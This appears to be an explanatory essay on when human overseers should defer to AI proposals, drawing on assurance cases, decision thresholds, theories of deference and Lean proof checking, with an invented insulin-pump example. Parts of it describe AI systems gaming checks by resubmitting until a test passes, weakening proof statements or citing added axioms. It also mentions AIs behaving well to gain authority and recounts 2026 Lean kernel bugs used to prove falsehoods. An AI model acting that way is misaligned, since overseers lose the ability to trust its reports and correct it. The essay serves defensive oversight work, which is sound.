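# When a human overseer should defer to an AI's proposal: proofs, arguments, evidence and their limits

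## What it means to defer to an AI's proposal

Deferring to an AI system means accepting its proposal because of the support it offers or because of its reliability, when one's own judgement alone would not have led to the same conclusion. Philosophers have long asked when a layperson should take an expert's word. Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants have had to decide how much proof and testing justifies putting a machine into service, and mathematicians and programmers have written software that checks proofs line by line. All this work bears on when deference to AI is reasonable, because one system can now give a person a conclusion, a long argument for it and a large set of test results together, and the person may have neither the time nor the knowledge to go through them.

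An overseer is a person or body with authority to accept or reject an AI system's proposals, such as an engineer who signs off a release, a hospital committee or a regulator. A proposal is an action, design, plan or conclusion that the system puts forward. Suppose an AI system recommends replacing a worn valve. An engineer defers if she would have kept the valve, or had no view about it, and replaces it because of what the AI system supplied. If she had already decided to replace it, she accepts the recommendation without deferring.

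### Checking, trusting and handing over

Accepting "because of the AI" covers situations that have little in common beyond the result.

In the mildest form of deference, the overseer checks the AI's reasons and finds them good. Suppose an accountant's software flags an invoice that the company seems to have paid twice, and she opens the ledger, finds both payments and agrees. She would not have found the error alone, but the ledger is now her evidence, so she could still believe it was an error even if she learned that the software is usually wrong. Some people would not call this deference at all. It is included here because she began with a different view, and because "checked" can mean anything from redoing every step to skimming a summary. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, draws a similar line when it decides whether decision-support software counts as a medical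 device. One of its criteria is whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

An overseer may instead trust a proposal without checking it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes a doctor who adopts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case weighed most in it. Since she does not have the reasons for the diagnosis, her justification has to come from something about the system, such as its record on similar patients. Theorists of rational deference disagree about whether the system's verdict should replace her own reasons or be added to them. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, draws the same distinction for evaluators, between output-focused evaluation, which looks at the work, and process-focused evaluation, which looks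 at what produced it. He doubts that techniques for helping people judge outputs can be extended without limit, since it seems hard to him to get average online crowd workers to the point where they could successfully evaluate new research in string theory. When people cannot judge the outputs even with help, an evaluator has to study how the system behaves on tasks they can judge and ask whether its good behaviour carries over.

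An overseer can also hand over a whole class of decisions by deciding in advance that proposals of a certain kind will go through without her. The software company StrongDM has done this with code. Its instructions to its AI agents, quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), include the line "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Such a decision needs a different kind of support, because it covers proposals that do not exist yet, so no one can check the reasons for them. The overseer can only ask how reliable the system is over the whole class, what automatic checks stand behind it, and how bad the worst proposal in the class could be. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies the risks of misaligned AI, treats such task-by-task handovers as likely to matter well before anyone considers full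 deference. Under full deference, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors and managing the risks.

These situations have no sharp boundaries, and an overseer can move from one to another without deciding to. She might check the first twenty proposals carefully, find them good, glance at the next fifty, and by the end of the year be approving proposals as a class instead of individually.

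### Why the question presses now

Something like this has happened in software engineering. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. Midway through, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of code changes they merged, with the help of AI tools. By the end, about 90% of changes carried the company's label for AI authorship. The volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level but the pool of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced roughly twice the load. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human review also became thinner, as the share of changes reviewed with a written comment fell from about 39% to about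 21%, while the share approved without a comment held at around half.

When a reviewer approves a change without comment, it is hard to tell whether she deferred. The record shows that she accepted the change, but not whether she checked it, trusted the tool that wrote it, or clicked a button because forty more were waiting.

This did no obvious harm. The share of changes that only undid earlier ones fell slightly over the period. He and his colleagues take that as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but claim no more, because a count of reversals misses slow-growing defects and outages. Their evidence also comes from a single company, which had no cap on its spending on AI tools.

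In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. The rate fell to 36% of its earlier level on changes with detectable AI use and to 46% on other changes. The drop could reflect better code as well as tired reviewers, but the same projects were also taking in much more code per contributor. Bodkin and colleagues add that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI systems write 75% or more of their new code. The firms that build the most capable AI systems are therefore among the overseers with the most code to review.

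### Validity, soundness and sufficiency

If the overseer has time to examine the support for a proposal, she can ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the premises are true, and whether the claim is probable enough to act on. A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the other two.

A proof or argument is valid if its conclusion must be true when its premises are. For example, if bus 9 runs every Sunday and today is Sunday, then bus 9 runs today. We can see that this follows without checking whether the premises are true. A valid argument can even have absurd premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that if every toaster is gold and everything gold is a time machine, then every toaster is a time machine.

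Soundness is validity together with true premises. The bus argument is sound if bus 9 really does run every Sunday and today really is Sunday. If the operator dropped the Sunday service last month, the argument is exactly as valid as before, and the passenger waits at the stop for nothing. (Computer scientists also apply the word to programs: a proof checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid proof.)

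Evidence is sufficient when it makes a claim probable enough for the decision at stake. Suppose a neighbour has caught bus 9 on each of the last four Sundays. Someone going to the park can rely on that as evidence that the bus will run this Sunday, but someone with a flight to catch needs more.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give a simple version of this last idea as an inequality. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby work on assurance cases, the structured arguments that developers of aircraft systems or reactor controls write to justify confidence in some critical property, usually safety. One might accept a claim *c* on evidence *e*, they suggest, when

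P(*c* | *e*) > *t*,

where P(*c* | *e*) is the probability that the claim is true given the evidence, and *t* is a threshold. The person going to the park and the person going to the airport have the same neighbour, the same evidence and the same probability. Only *t* differs. Sufficiency therefore belongs to the evidence and the decision together, and it makes no sense to call a set of test results sufficient without naming what they are sufficient for.

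As well as a high number, Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence that discriminates between the claim and its negation, meaning evidence that is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Five people waiting at the stop would normally support the claim that the Sunday bus still runs. But if the operator announces cuts only on a web page that nobody reads, those five people would be there whether or not the bus had been cut, so their presence is not evidence that it runs.

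Validity is usually the easiest of the three to check. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), it depends on the structure of the assurance case. Every step must connect to the rest, there must be a single claim at the top, and every branch must end in evidence or a declared assumption. Software can confirm all of that, but it can't confirm soundness, because someone has to judge whether each premise is true of the actual machine in the real world. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that fallible people cannot know this. They ask instead for a search for doubts thorough enough that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. In practice, then, assessing soundness means assessing the evidence for each premise.

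An overseer can also err by rejecting a proposal just because the argument for it fails. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, both invalid and unsound arguments can have true conclusions. Finding a flaw in an AI system's reasoning therefore removes one reason to accept the proposal but doesn't show that the proposal is bad.

None of the three properties is the same as being convincing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that if AI agents took over much of the research meant to keep more powerful AI systems safe, the result could be safety assessments that are compelling and badly wrong. This could happen even if no agent were scheming, that is, deliberately pretending to share its overseers' aims while pursuing others. The paper's reason is that much of this research consists of tasks without clear standards of success, on which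 human judgement errs systematically, so the errors reviewers tend to miss would get through. An overseer's sense of being persuaded is therefore weak evidence on the questions where she most needs help.

### Correct and safe

Even a sound argument may not establish the claim the overseer needs. A claim is correct if it is true, and a proposal is safe if acting on it does no unacceptable harm. A navigation app may correctly report that the shortest way home is over a mountain pass, but that route is unsafe in January, when the road is covered in ice. A false claim can also be safe to act on. For example, someone who believes a mistaken forecast of rain carries an umbrella they don't need.

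Software engineers met this problem early, through specifications. A specification states what a system must do or must never do, in a formal language that a computer can check. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a warning from Cliff Jones, who helped develop VDM, an early method for reasoning mathematically about programs, that the most anyone can prove, even in theory, is that a program satisfies its specification. Whether the specification "actually does something useful" is not a mathematical question. A program can be proved correct and still hurt people because its specification left out the thing that hurts them.

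The overseer still has to judge whether a harm is unacceptable, considering how bad it is, who bears it and whether anyone can undo it. She has to apply that judgement to rejecting the proposal as well as accepting it, because rejection also has consequences. Lange warns that irrational scepticism towards AI can mean replacing a better judgement with a less reliable human one. Keeping the present arrangement is not automatically the cautious choice if it is injuring people at a known rate.

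### An invented case: the insulin pump

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers.

An insulin pump is a small device that people with type 1 diabetes wear to deliver insulin under the skin throughout the day. In many pumps, software sets the dose using readings from a glucose sensor. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar, which can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little lets blood sugar rise, which causes harm more slowly but can also kill.

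A manufacturer sells an insulin pump, and patients have used version 4 of its dosing software for six years. The engineer responsible for the software is the overseer, and no new version is released without her approval. An AI system that the company uses for development proposes version 5, which predicts each patient's blood sugar two hours ahead and adjusts the dose every five minutes. On her own judgment, the engineer would keep version 4. She knows how it fails and what its faults are, chiefly that it lets blood sugar run high after meals. She can read the code of version 5, but that doesn't tell her how the new prediction method will behave across thousands of different patients.

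The AI system offers this in support:

- A formal proof, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. It establishes that the dosing code never commands more insulin in any one hour than a dose limit, which the software works out for each patient from body weight.
- A written argument that the limit protects patients. An hour of insulin at the limit can lower blood sugar only so fast; from a normal level, the fall to a dangerous one takes at least 40 minutes; the pump's alarm sounds well before that; and a patient who hears the alarm has time to eat some sugar.
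- Test results. In a simulation of 2,000 virtual patients over 30 days each, which makes 60,000 patient-days, version 5 caused no severe episode of low blood sugar and kept patients in the healthy range 74% of the time, against 66% for version 4. Fifty real pumps also ran version 5 on a laboratory bench for two weeks, and none delivered more than the limit.

The engineer and her colleagues have accepted about forty of the AI system's earlier proposals. All were changes to alarms, menus and battery management, and none has led to a recall.

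She first has to decide whether version 5 should replace version 4 for the people who wear the pump, but the proof is about the code, the argument is about the limit, and the test results come from virtual patients and pumps on a bench. She could work through all three until she understands the reasons well enough to decide for herself, or she could sign because of the record of the forty earlier proposals. The company's management, which would like faster releases, has suggested a standing rule that would let any future version go out without her signature if it comes with a checked proof and a clean simulation.

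## Deciding how sure to be before accepting

The engineer must decide how sure to be before replacing version 4 with version 5. That level of confidence is the threshold *t* in Bloomfield and Rushby's inequality, and its value follows from the possible gains and losses.

### The acceptance threshold

Call a proposal right if carrying it out would turn out better than the overseer's own plan, and wrong if it would turn out worse. Compared with her plan, accepting a right proposal gains some amount *G* and accepting a wrong one loses some amount *L*. If she thinks the proposal is right with probability *p*, accepting it changes the outcome on average by

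*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

She should accept when this is above zero, which means when *pG* + *pL* > *L*, or

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Version 5 would give pump patients more time each day in the healthy range if it is right, but would send some of them into seizures if it is wrong. Suppose the engineer judges that a wrong release would do 99 times as much harm as a right one would do good, so that *G* = 1 and *L* = 99. Her threshold is then 99/100, or 99%. If she is 95% sure that version 5 is right, she should still keep version 4, because the expected value of switching is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99 = −4.

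Suppose she could try version 5 on thirty adults for a week in a hospital, where nurses measure their blood sugar every hour and can switch any pump back to version 4. Most of the harm in *L* came from low blood sugar that nobody would notice in time, and the nurses would notice it. If the trial gains 1 when version 5 is right and loses 0.25 when it is wrong, the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. An engineer who thinks version 5 is 50% likely to be right should run the trial and refuse the release.

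Her figure of 99 is a guess, and an error in it can matter more than the change in the threshold suggests. If *L* were 50, the threshold would fall only from 99% to 98%, but she would be accepting about twice the chance of a wrong release.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is the formula above, with *B* as the gain and *H* as the loss. *Rational decision making in medicine* says the threshold links evidence, which comes in degrees, to a yes-or-no decision.

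Doctors can also order a test before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, who developed the medical rule, accounts for this with two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. The test is worth its own risks only if the probability is between the two. The engineer's hospital trial is a test of this kind.

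The formula assumes that *L* stays the same whatever *p* is. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this often fails in medicine. For example, when a patient has already had one blood clot, doctors diagnose a recurrence by finding a new clot, the event that treatment should prevent. If they use the new clot both to define the disease and to measure the harm of not treating it, they count it twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead take the patient's condition as certain and ask how likely a new clot must be before treatment is worthwhile. This threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. If a blood thinner caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of new clots, and a bleed were as bad as a clot, patients should take it once their risk of a new clot passed 2.5%.

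The engineer has a similar difficulty. Both versions will eventually cause a severe low in somebody, and "wrong" could mean one extra seizure a year or one a day, so no single *L* fits both rates. She could divide "wrong" into grades, give each its own probability and loss, and add up the expected losses.

She also has to decide whose gains and losses to count. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much worse a patient finds the harms of treatment than those of the disease. A patient who minded a bleed twice as much as a clot would have a threshold of 5% in the example above, not 2.5%. Pump patients also weigh harms differently. Someone who lives alone may fear low blood sugar at night most, while someone whose eyesight is already failing may care more about years of high blood sugar. Faster releases benefit the company, and if management wants that benefit to count towards *G*,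 it should say so.

A team can take every precaution it knows of and still fall short of the threshold. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that when an AI system's aims may still differ from people's after training, developers' use of every available safety measure is no reason to accept the remaining risk. The paper's conditions for accepting that risk are that it is limited and justified, and that people can still revise their assessment of it. The last condition is much easier to meet with thirty patients in a hospital than with every patient at home.

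### What a passed check is worth

To use the threshold, the engineer needs a value for *p*. Suppose that before running a check she thinks version 5 is as likely to be right as wrong, so her prior probability is 0.5. The check passes 95% of right proposals and has a false-pass rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 such proposals, 500 are right and 475 of them pass; 500 are wrong and 25 of them pass. So 475 of the 500 passes are right. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

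P(right | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

The answer matches the check's pass rate for correct proposals only because the overseer started with a 0.5 probability that the proposal was correct. If only one proposal in ten were correct, then out of 1,000 proposals, 95 correct ones and 45 wrong ones would pass, and a proposal that passed would have a 68% chance of being correct.

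Working in odds is often easier. A pass multiplies the odds that the proposal is right by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which takes the engineer from 1:1 to 19:1. She needs 99:1 to release version 5, so this check alone can't justify the release. A check with a false-pass rate just under 1% could. Passing a second check as good as the first could also justify it, since 19 × 19 gives odds of 361:1, but only if the two checks err independently. Two simulations built on the same model of how the body absorbs insulin would probably miss the same faults.

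The check can still change the engineer's decision about the hospital trial, but only if version 5 fails it. Her prior of 50% was already above the 20% threshold, so a pass wouldn't change her decision. A failure would lower her probability to 5%, and she should then cancel the trial.

Suppose the AI system can resubmit a proposal until it passes, and the engineer sees only the pass. Perhaps the system makes a cosmetic change each time, or the simulation draws new virtual patients on every run. If the tries are independent, a wrong proposal passes at least once in 20 tries with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Nearly every right proposal also passes eventually, so the chance that a passed proposal is right falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64), or about 61%.

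| Tries allowed | Wrong proposals that pass at least once | Chance that a passed proposal is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 82% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | 52% |

The damage comes from hiding the failures. If the engineer could see the full record, one failure and one pass would cancel out and leave her 50% sure that the proposal was right. A pass after nineteen failures would make her almost certain that it was wrong. She would also need to know what changed between tries, because if the AI system fixed a real fault, the earlier failures were of a different proposal.

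An AI system that searches for whatever passes can weaken a test more than twenty blind tries do. A false-pass rate is an average over a set of wrong proposals, usually ordinary mistakes, and such a search won't produce a typical set. Suppose that 5% of faulty dosing programs pass the simulation because they go wrong only during hard exercise, and none of the virtual patients exercises hard. A search that keeps the programs with the best scores will keep these and discard the other faulty ones. Nearly every wrong proposal that reaches the engineer will then pass the simulation, so a pass should barely change her confidence. This can happen even if nobody intends to deceive her, for example if the company tunes version 5 on the same 2,000 virtual patients it later uses to test it.

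An overseer can slow this down by keeping some tests secret and limiting and counting the attempts. But no amount of searching weakens a check with a false-pass rate of exactly zero, because no wrong proposal can pass it. A sound proof checker has this property, but only for the formal statement it checks.

### What to do with one's own view

The engineer herself thinks she should keep version 4, and she has to decide what to do with that opinion after hearing from a better judge.

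On the pre-emption view, which the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski have defended for human authorities, the authority's verdict replaces the overseer's own reasons. Lange formulates a version for AI and sets out the main argument for it, which is based on track records. If an adviser is reliably better than the overseer, she will be right most often if she simply follows it, and mixing in her own view can only bring her accuracy back towards what it would be without the adviser.

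To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that on yes-or-no questions the AI system is right 95% of the time and the engineer 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions they will disagree on about 23. The AI system will be right on 19 of those and the engineer on 4. If she always follows it, she gets 95 right. If she overrules it in a quarter of their disagreements, chosen at random, she gets about 91.

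One objection is that an authority can be more reliable overall and still miss something the layperson knows. Lange thinks this problem is worse with AI, because a system's impressive record leads users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption can trap people in corrupt communities, since someone who has set aside her own reasons has no basis left for questioning a bad authority. Lange thinks AI worsens this problem too, because AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. (That is less true of systems that write out their reasoning, though the reasoning may not be what produced the answer.) Other critics object that the layperson gives up her reasons and gets none in return, as a doctor does when she adopts an unexplained diagnosis.

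A defender of pre-emption can reply to Lackey that the view applies only to reliable authorities. A cult leader was never reliable, so the followers' mistake was in choosing whom to trust. That seems right, but an overseer has to keep making that choice. A system that was reliable last year may have changed since, and she may notice only because its answers conflict with her own reasons.

Total-evidence views, which Lackey and others defend, treat the authority's verdict as a weighty reason to add to one's own. Lange adapts this to AI with a rule that users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

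The track-record argument is also the main objection to this view, since the engineer lost four correct answers in a hundred by overruling the AI system at random. If she instead overrules it only when she has relevant information that the system lacked, she may well be right in most of those cases. But she has to be able to recognize them, and overconfident people will see them too often. Lange's rule is also vague about how much weight the verdict should carry, and it requires the user to defer when none of the four conditions applies, which in practice is close to pre-emption. Lange concedes that the rule is also demanding and that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities.

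The same invented figures give a better reason for keeping one's own view. When the AI system and the engineer agree, they are right in 76 cases out of 77, or 99% of the time. When they disagree, the AI system is right in 19 out of 23, or 83%. So even if she always sides with it, her own opinion should affect how sure she is. If a decision requires 90% confidence, she should accept when they agree and refuse when they disagree. If she relied only on the AI system's overall accuracy of 95%, she would accept every time. Deferring when she holds a contrary view means accepting the AI system's answer in the cases where, in this example, it is least reliable.

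A pre-emptionist could answer that she should then let the system's record in disagreements replace her judgement. This seems a good answer, and it gives the overseer a specific figure to ask for. That figure can be very different if the errors aren't independent. For example, if the AI system erred only on questions the engineer also got wrong, it would be right in every disagreement.

She has no such record for version 5. None of the forty earlier proposals concerned dosing, and on Lange's rule that difference in domain is enough reason not to defer. Suppose she also remembers complaints about sensors that read too high after a hot shower, which appear nowhere in the simulation. Those complaints would be a reason the AI system plausibly didn't consider. She could give them to the system and ask for a new assessment, as Lange suggests, or weigh them herself.

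### Trusting an adviser with every decision

Management wants to go further and let future versions through without her signature. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition of deference that fits this case. You defer to an expert if, whatever decision you faced, you would rather let the expert's opinions settle it than your own. The paper compares this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert decides using their own probabilities and your values, so the question of whether the expert wants what you want doesn't arise yet.

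An older principle, Reflection, requires you to adopt the expert's exact probabilities once you learn them. It fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose a forecaster is only 80% sure that she is the best forecaster available. If you assume that she is, you must be 100% sure of it, so you can't also adopt her 80%. Under a popular revision, you adopt the probabilities the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak, because it lets you defer to an adviser who always gives 80% to the false alternative.

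They propose a condition called total trust. Whenever you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity *X* is at least *t*, your own estimate must be at least *t* too:

E_you(*X* | E_expert(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*.

You don't have to match the expert's figure. It is a theorem that you totally trust an expert if and only if you would weakly prefer to delegate every decision to that expert, meaning you never expect to do worse by delegating.

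Suppose a valuer prices used machines in steps of £1,000, and whenever she puts one at £10,000 or more, you expect it to be worth only £8,000. Then you don't totally trust her. Someone offers you a choice between such a machine and £9,900 in cash. If the valuer chooses for you, she will take the machine whenever she puts it at £10,000 or more, and each time you will expect to be £1,900 worse off than with the cash. You would do better to take the cash every time. Whenever you don't totally trust an expert, someone can construct a decision like this, so if you would delegate every decision to an expert, you must totally trust them. Dorst and colleagues also prove the converse, and show that both conditions are equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

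Dorst and colleagues accept that most deference is local. For example, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. For deference on a single question, they had proved only that willingness to delegate implies total trust, and left the converse as a conjecture.

### When the adviser wants something else

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, drop the assumption that the AI system shares the overseer's values. They prove that the overseer can rationally prefer to delegate every decision only if the system would share all her strict preferences between actions once she learned what it believes and wants. She must also agree with it about which of two events is more likely, except that she may consider them equally likely when it does not.

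The condition is so strict because "every decision" includes decisions that someone could construct around a single disagreement. Suppose that if the AI system is a certain way, the overseer would prefer action *a* but the system would choose action *b*. Someone could then construct two plans that differ only in whether they lead to *a* or *b* when the system is that way, and she can only lose by delegating the choice between them.

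Disagreement matters less if the class of decisions is small. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on rain, which is easier to follow in pence. A ticket pays £1 if it rains, and the overseer doesn't yet know its price. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The AI system will say either 60% or 40%, and she considers it far too cautious: if it says 60% she will be certain of rain, and if it says 40% she will be certain of none. It buys a ticket when its probability of rain is higher than the price. Her expected gains are:

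| Price of ticket | She decides alone | AI system decides | She hears its forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30p | 20p | 20p | 35p |
| 45p | 5p | 27.5p | 27.5p |
| 50p | 0p | 25p | 25p |
| 90p | 0p | 0p | 5p |

At 45p, for example, she would buy the ticket and gain 5p on average. The AI system would buy only when it forecasts 60%, which happens half the time, and would then gain 55p. She does no worse by delegating than by deciding alone, whatever the price. She still disagrees with the system, because at 90p she would buy after seeing a 60% forecast and it would not. She does best by seeing the forecast and deciding for herself, which supports the total-evidence view when there is time to do this.

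The wider theorem doesn't apply here, as we can see by adding another kind of bet, a plan to buy a 90p ticket only if the AI system says 60%. She expects to gain 5p from this plan, but the system would turn it down. Once such plans are among the possible decisions, she can no longer prefer to delegate all of them.

In this example the overseer and the AI system want the same thing, so Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the paper, present it as a disagreement in belief. Their case for delegating to a misaligned agent rests instead on reach, meaning the range of problems and options available to the agent. Alice receives one of three boxes at random and can open it or leave it. Bob receives one of five, the same three plus two that never contain a loss. Both open a box if its average contents are not negative. By simple averages, Alice can expect about 0.67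 from her boxes and Bob 1.9 from his. Suppose Bob charges a fee of 1 to act for Alice. Their interests differ, because he wants the fee and she would rather not pay it, but she would still gain by delegating to him.

This misalignment is very mild, because Bob still opens exactly the boxes Alice would want him to. Herrmann and colleagues add that even an agent trying to harm her could be worth using if its worst option were better than her best. They also note that an agent's reach can make things much worse if it includes worse options. Their examples show that delegating despite misalignment can be rational, but not how often it is.

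The theorem depends on strong assumptions. There are finitely many possible states of the world. The overseer and the AI system both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility, and the system is certain of its own beliefs and values. When the system is indifferent between options, it may choose either. Any two actions can be combined into a plan that takes one if a given event occurs and the other if it doesn't. The overseer can also get either of two outcomes for certain, and she prefers one to the other. Herrmann and colleagues admit that neural networks rarely meet these assumptions, since their preferences can be inconsistent or change with context. They argue that if delegating everything to a transparent, rational agent demands so much, delegating everything to an opaque one will be harder still. That is plausible, although the theorem doesn't prove it. The model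 also leaves out agents that behave well now so that they will be given more authority later.

Management's standing rule would cover any future version of the pump's software. This is narrower than a rule for every possible decision, but it is still open-ended, because later versions could change the dosing, sensors and alarms in combinations that nobody has considered. The engineer would have much better grounds for a rule limited to the wording of menus, where she already has some record and can say how bad the worst proposal could be.

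## Checking a formal proof and the statement it proves

The pump engineer has a Lean proof that version 5 keeps to the hourly dose limit. A sound proof checker will never accept a proof of a false statement, however many attempts are made. But she still needs to know whether Lean could have accepted a bad proof, and whether the statement it accepted means what she thinks it means. A computer can do nearly all the work of answering the first question, but the second needs a person who knows what the pump is supposed to do.

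### Why nobody has to read the proof

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but once someone suggests 83 and 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them, no matter how that person found them.

Lean's developers (2026) describe it as both a programming language and a proof assistant. A finished Lean proof is also a piece of data, built from elementary steps. The statement it proves is its *type*, roughly as "whole number" is the type of the number 7. A small program called the kernel computes the proof's type by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. If the two match, the proof is valid.

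Everything outside the kernel can be complicated and unreliable. The AI system may guess, try thousands of dead ends, or call tactics, which are programs that search for pieces of a proof. If any of this leads to a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it. The engineer can therefore accept a million-step proof that no human has read, provided she trusts the kernel, which is small enough for specialists to check carefully. In principle she doesn't have to trust the AI system at all, because the kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whatever its source.

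Lean's official kernel, written in C++, depends on a library called GMP for arithmetic with very large numbers. According to the August release notes for Lean 4.33.1, Lean now requires a recent version of GMP because bugs in older versions can, in rare cases, make its results unsound. A kernel that didn't use GMP would catch such an error. This is one reason to have independently written kernels, such as nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them is wrong, and someone can find out which.

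### Running the check

Before the AI system starts on the proof, the engineer or a colleague should write the formal statement and every definition it uses, and keep them in a file that the system can't edit. Otherwise the system may prove something easier, even without being dishonest. For example, after a hundred failed attempts, adding the assumption that the patient weighs at least 40 kg may look like a sensible repair. The proof would then not cover lighter patients, even though children also wear the pump.

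It is too late in her case, because the AI system wrote the statement and the proof together. She can still ask a colleague to write the statement from the safety requirement, without looking at the system's version, and then check whether the proof establishes the colleague's statement.

Next she compiles the proof in a current version of Lean. Compiling turns the file into objects that the kernel can check and runs the kernel on them. If this produces an error, she doesn't have a proof yet. A file can also compile with parts of the proof missing, because Lean lets people with unfinished work write `sorry` where a proof should go and accepts the rest of the file with a warning.

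The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms (statements assumed without proof) that the theorem depends on, including any in imported files. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. A `sorry` appears in the list as an extra axiom, so the command exposes gaps that a warning may not. Any file can also declare any statement to be an axiom, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that a prover can then "prove" the statement by citing it. The command exposes this too. If the list for the dosing theorem included an axiom called `limit_respected`, the engineer could reject the proof without checking further.

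She should also forbid shortcuts that add to what she has to trust, such as `native_decide`, which settles a question by compiling a program, running it and taking its answer as correct. It is quick for large calculations, but a proof that uses it depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known bugs in this part of Lean have produced proofs of `False`, a statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows.

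A Lean file can also run its own programs while Lean compiles it. People use this ability to write tactics, but a hostile file could use it to interfere with a kernel running in the same process. Comparator, a tool from the Lean community, keeps the file's programs separate from the kernel. The overseer supplies her statement and a list of permitted axioms, and the AI system supplies its solution. Comparator compiles the solution in isolation and exports the finished proof to a plain file. It then checks that the exported proof establishes her statement using only the axioms on her list.

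Lastly, she runs the exported proof through an independently written kernel such as nanoda. A second check adds most when its errors are independent of the first check's, but errors in different kernels have turned out not to be independent.

### False proofs that passed

In the summer of 2026, people working with AI systems found several ways to make Lean accept false proofs. Patrick Hulin found one with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July in Lean 4.32.1. It worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. It didn't work against Comparator.

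A more serious case followed three days later, involving the Collatz conjecture. Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. The conjecture is that you always reach 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes the Lean developers' explanation that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour. They describe the fault as a programming mistake in the kernel, not a flaw in the theory behind it.

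This bug did work against Comparator, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2. An out-of-date copy of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of a separate bug that nanoda's developers had fixed about a week earlier. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling these definitions was translated from the official code. Kumar believed the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs came to light together because AI models had become good enough to find them.

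The Lean developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since it took two distinct bugs to defeat it, but that people need current versions of both kernels. That is fair, but the disproof contained an expression that the old nanoda happened to accept, exactly where the official kernel never checked. Someone who can run both kernels can keep searching for a proof that gets past both. When a proof comes from such a search, multiplying the kernels' error rates greatly underestimates the chance that both wrongly accept it.

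In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more routes to a proof of `False`, which he had found using the company's internal models. nanoda caught the false proofs built on one of them. Another worked by corrupting the computer's memory. It needed at least 18 GB of free memory and did not affect kernels that don't share the official one's underlying software. The false proof from the third passed both nanoda and the official kernel because they had the same bug, which the developers believe lean4lean did not have. Since lean4lean would have missed the July error, which a current nanoda would have caught, there is some reason to run all three kernels.

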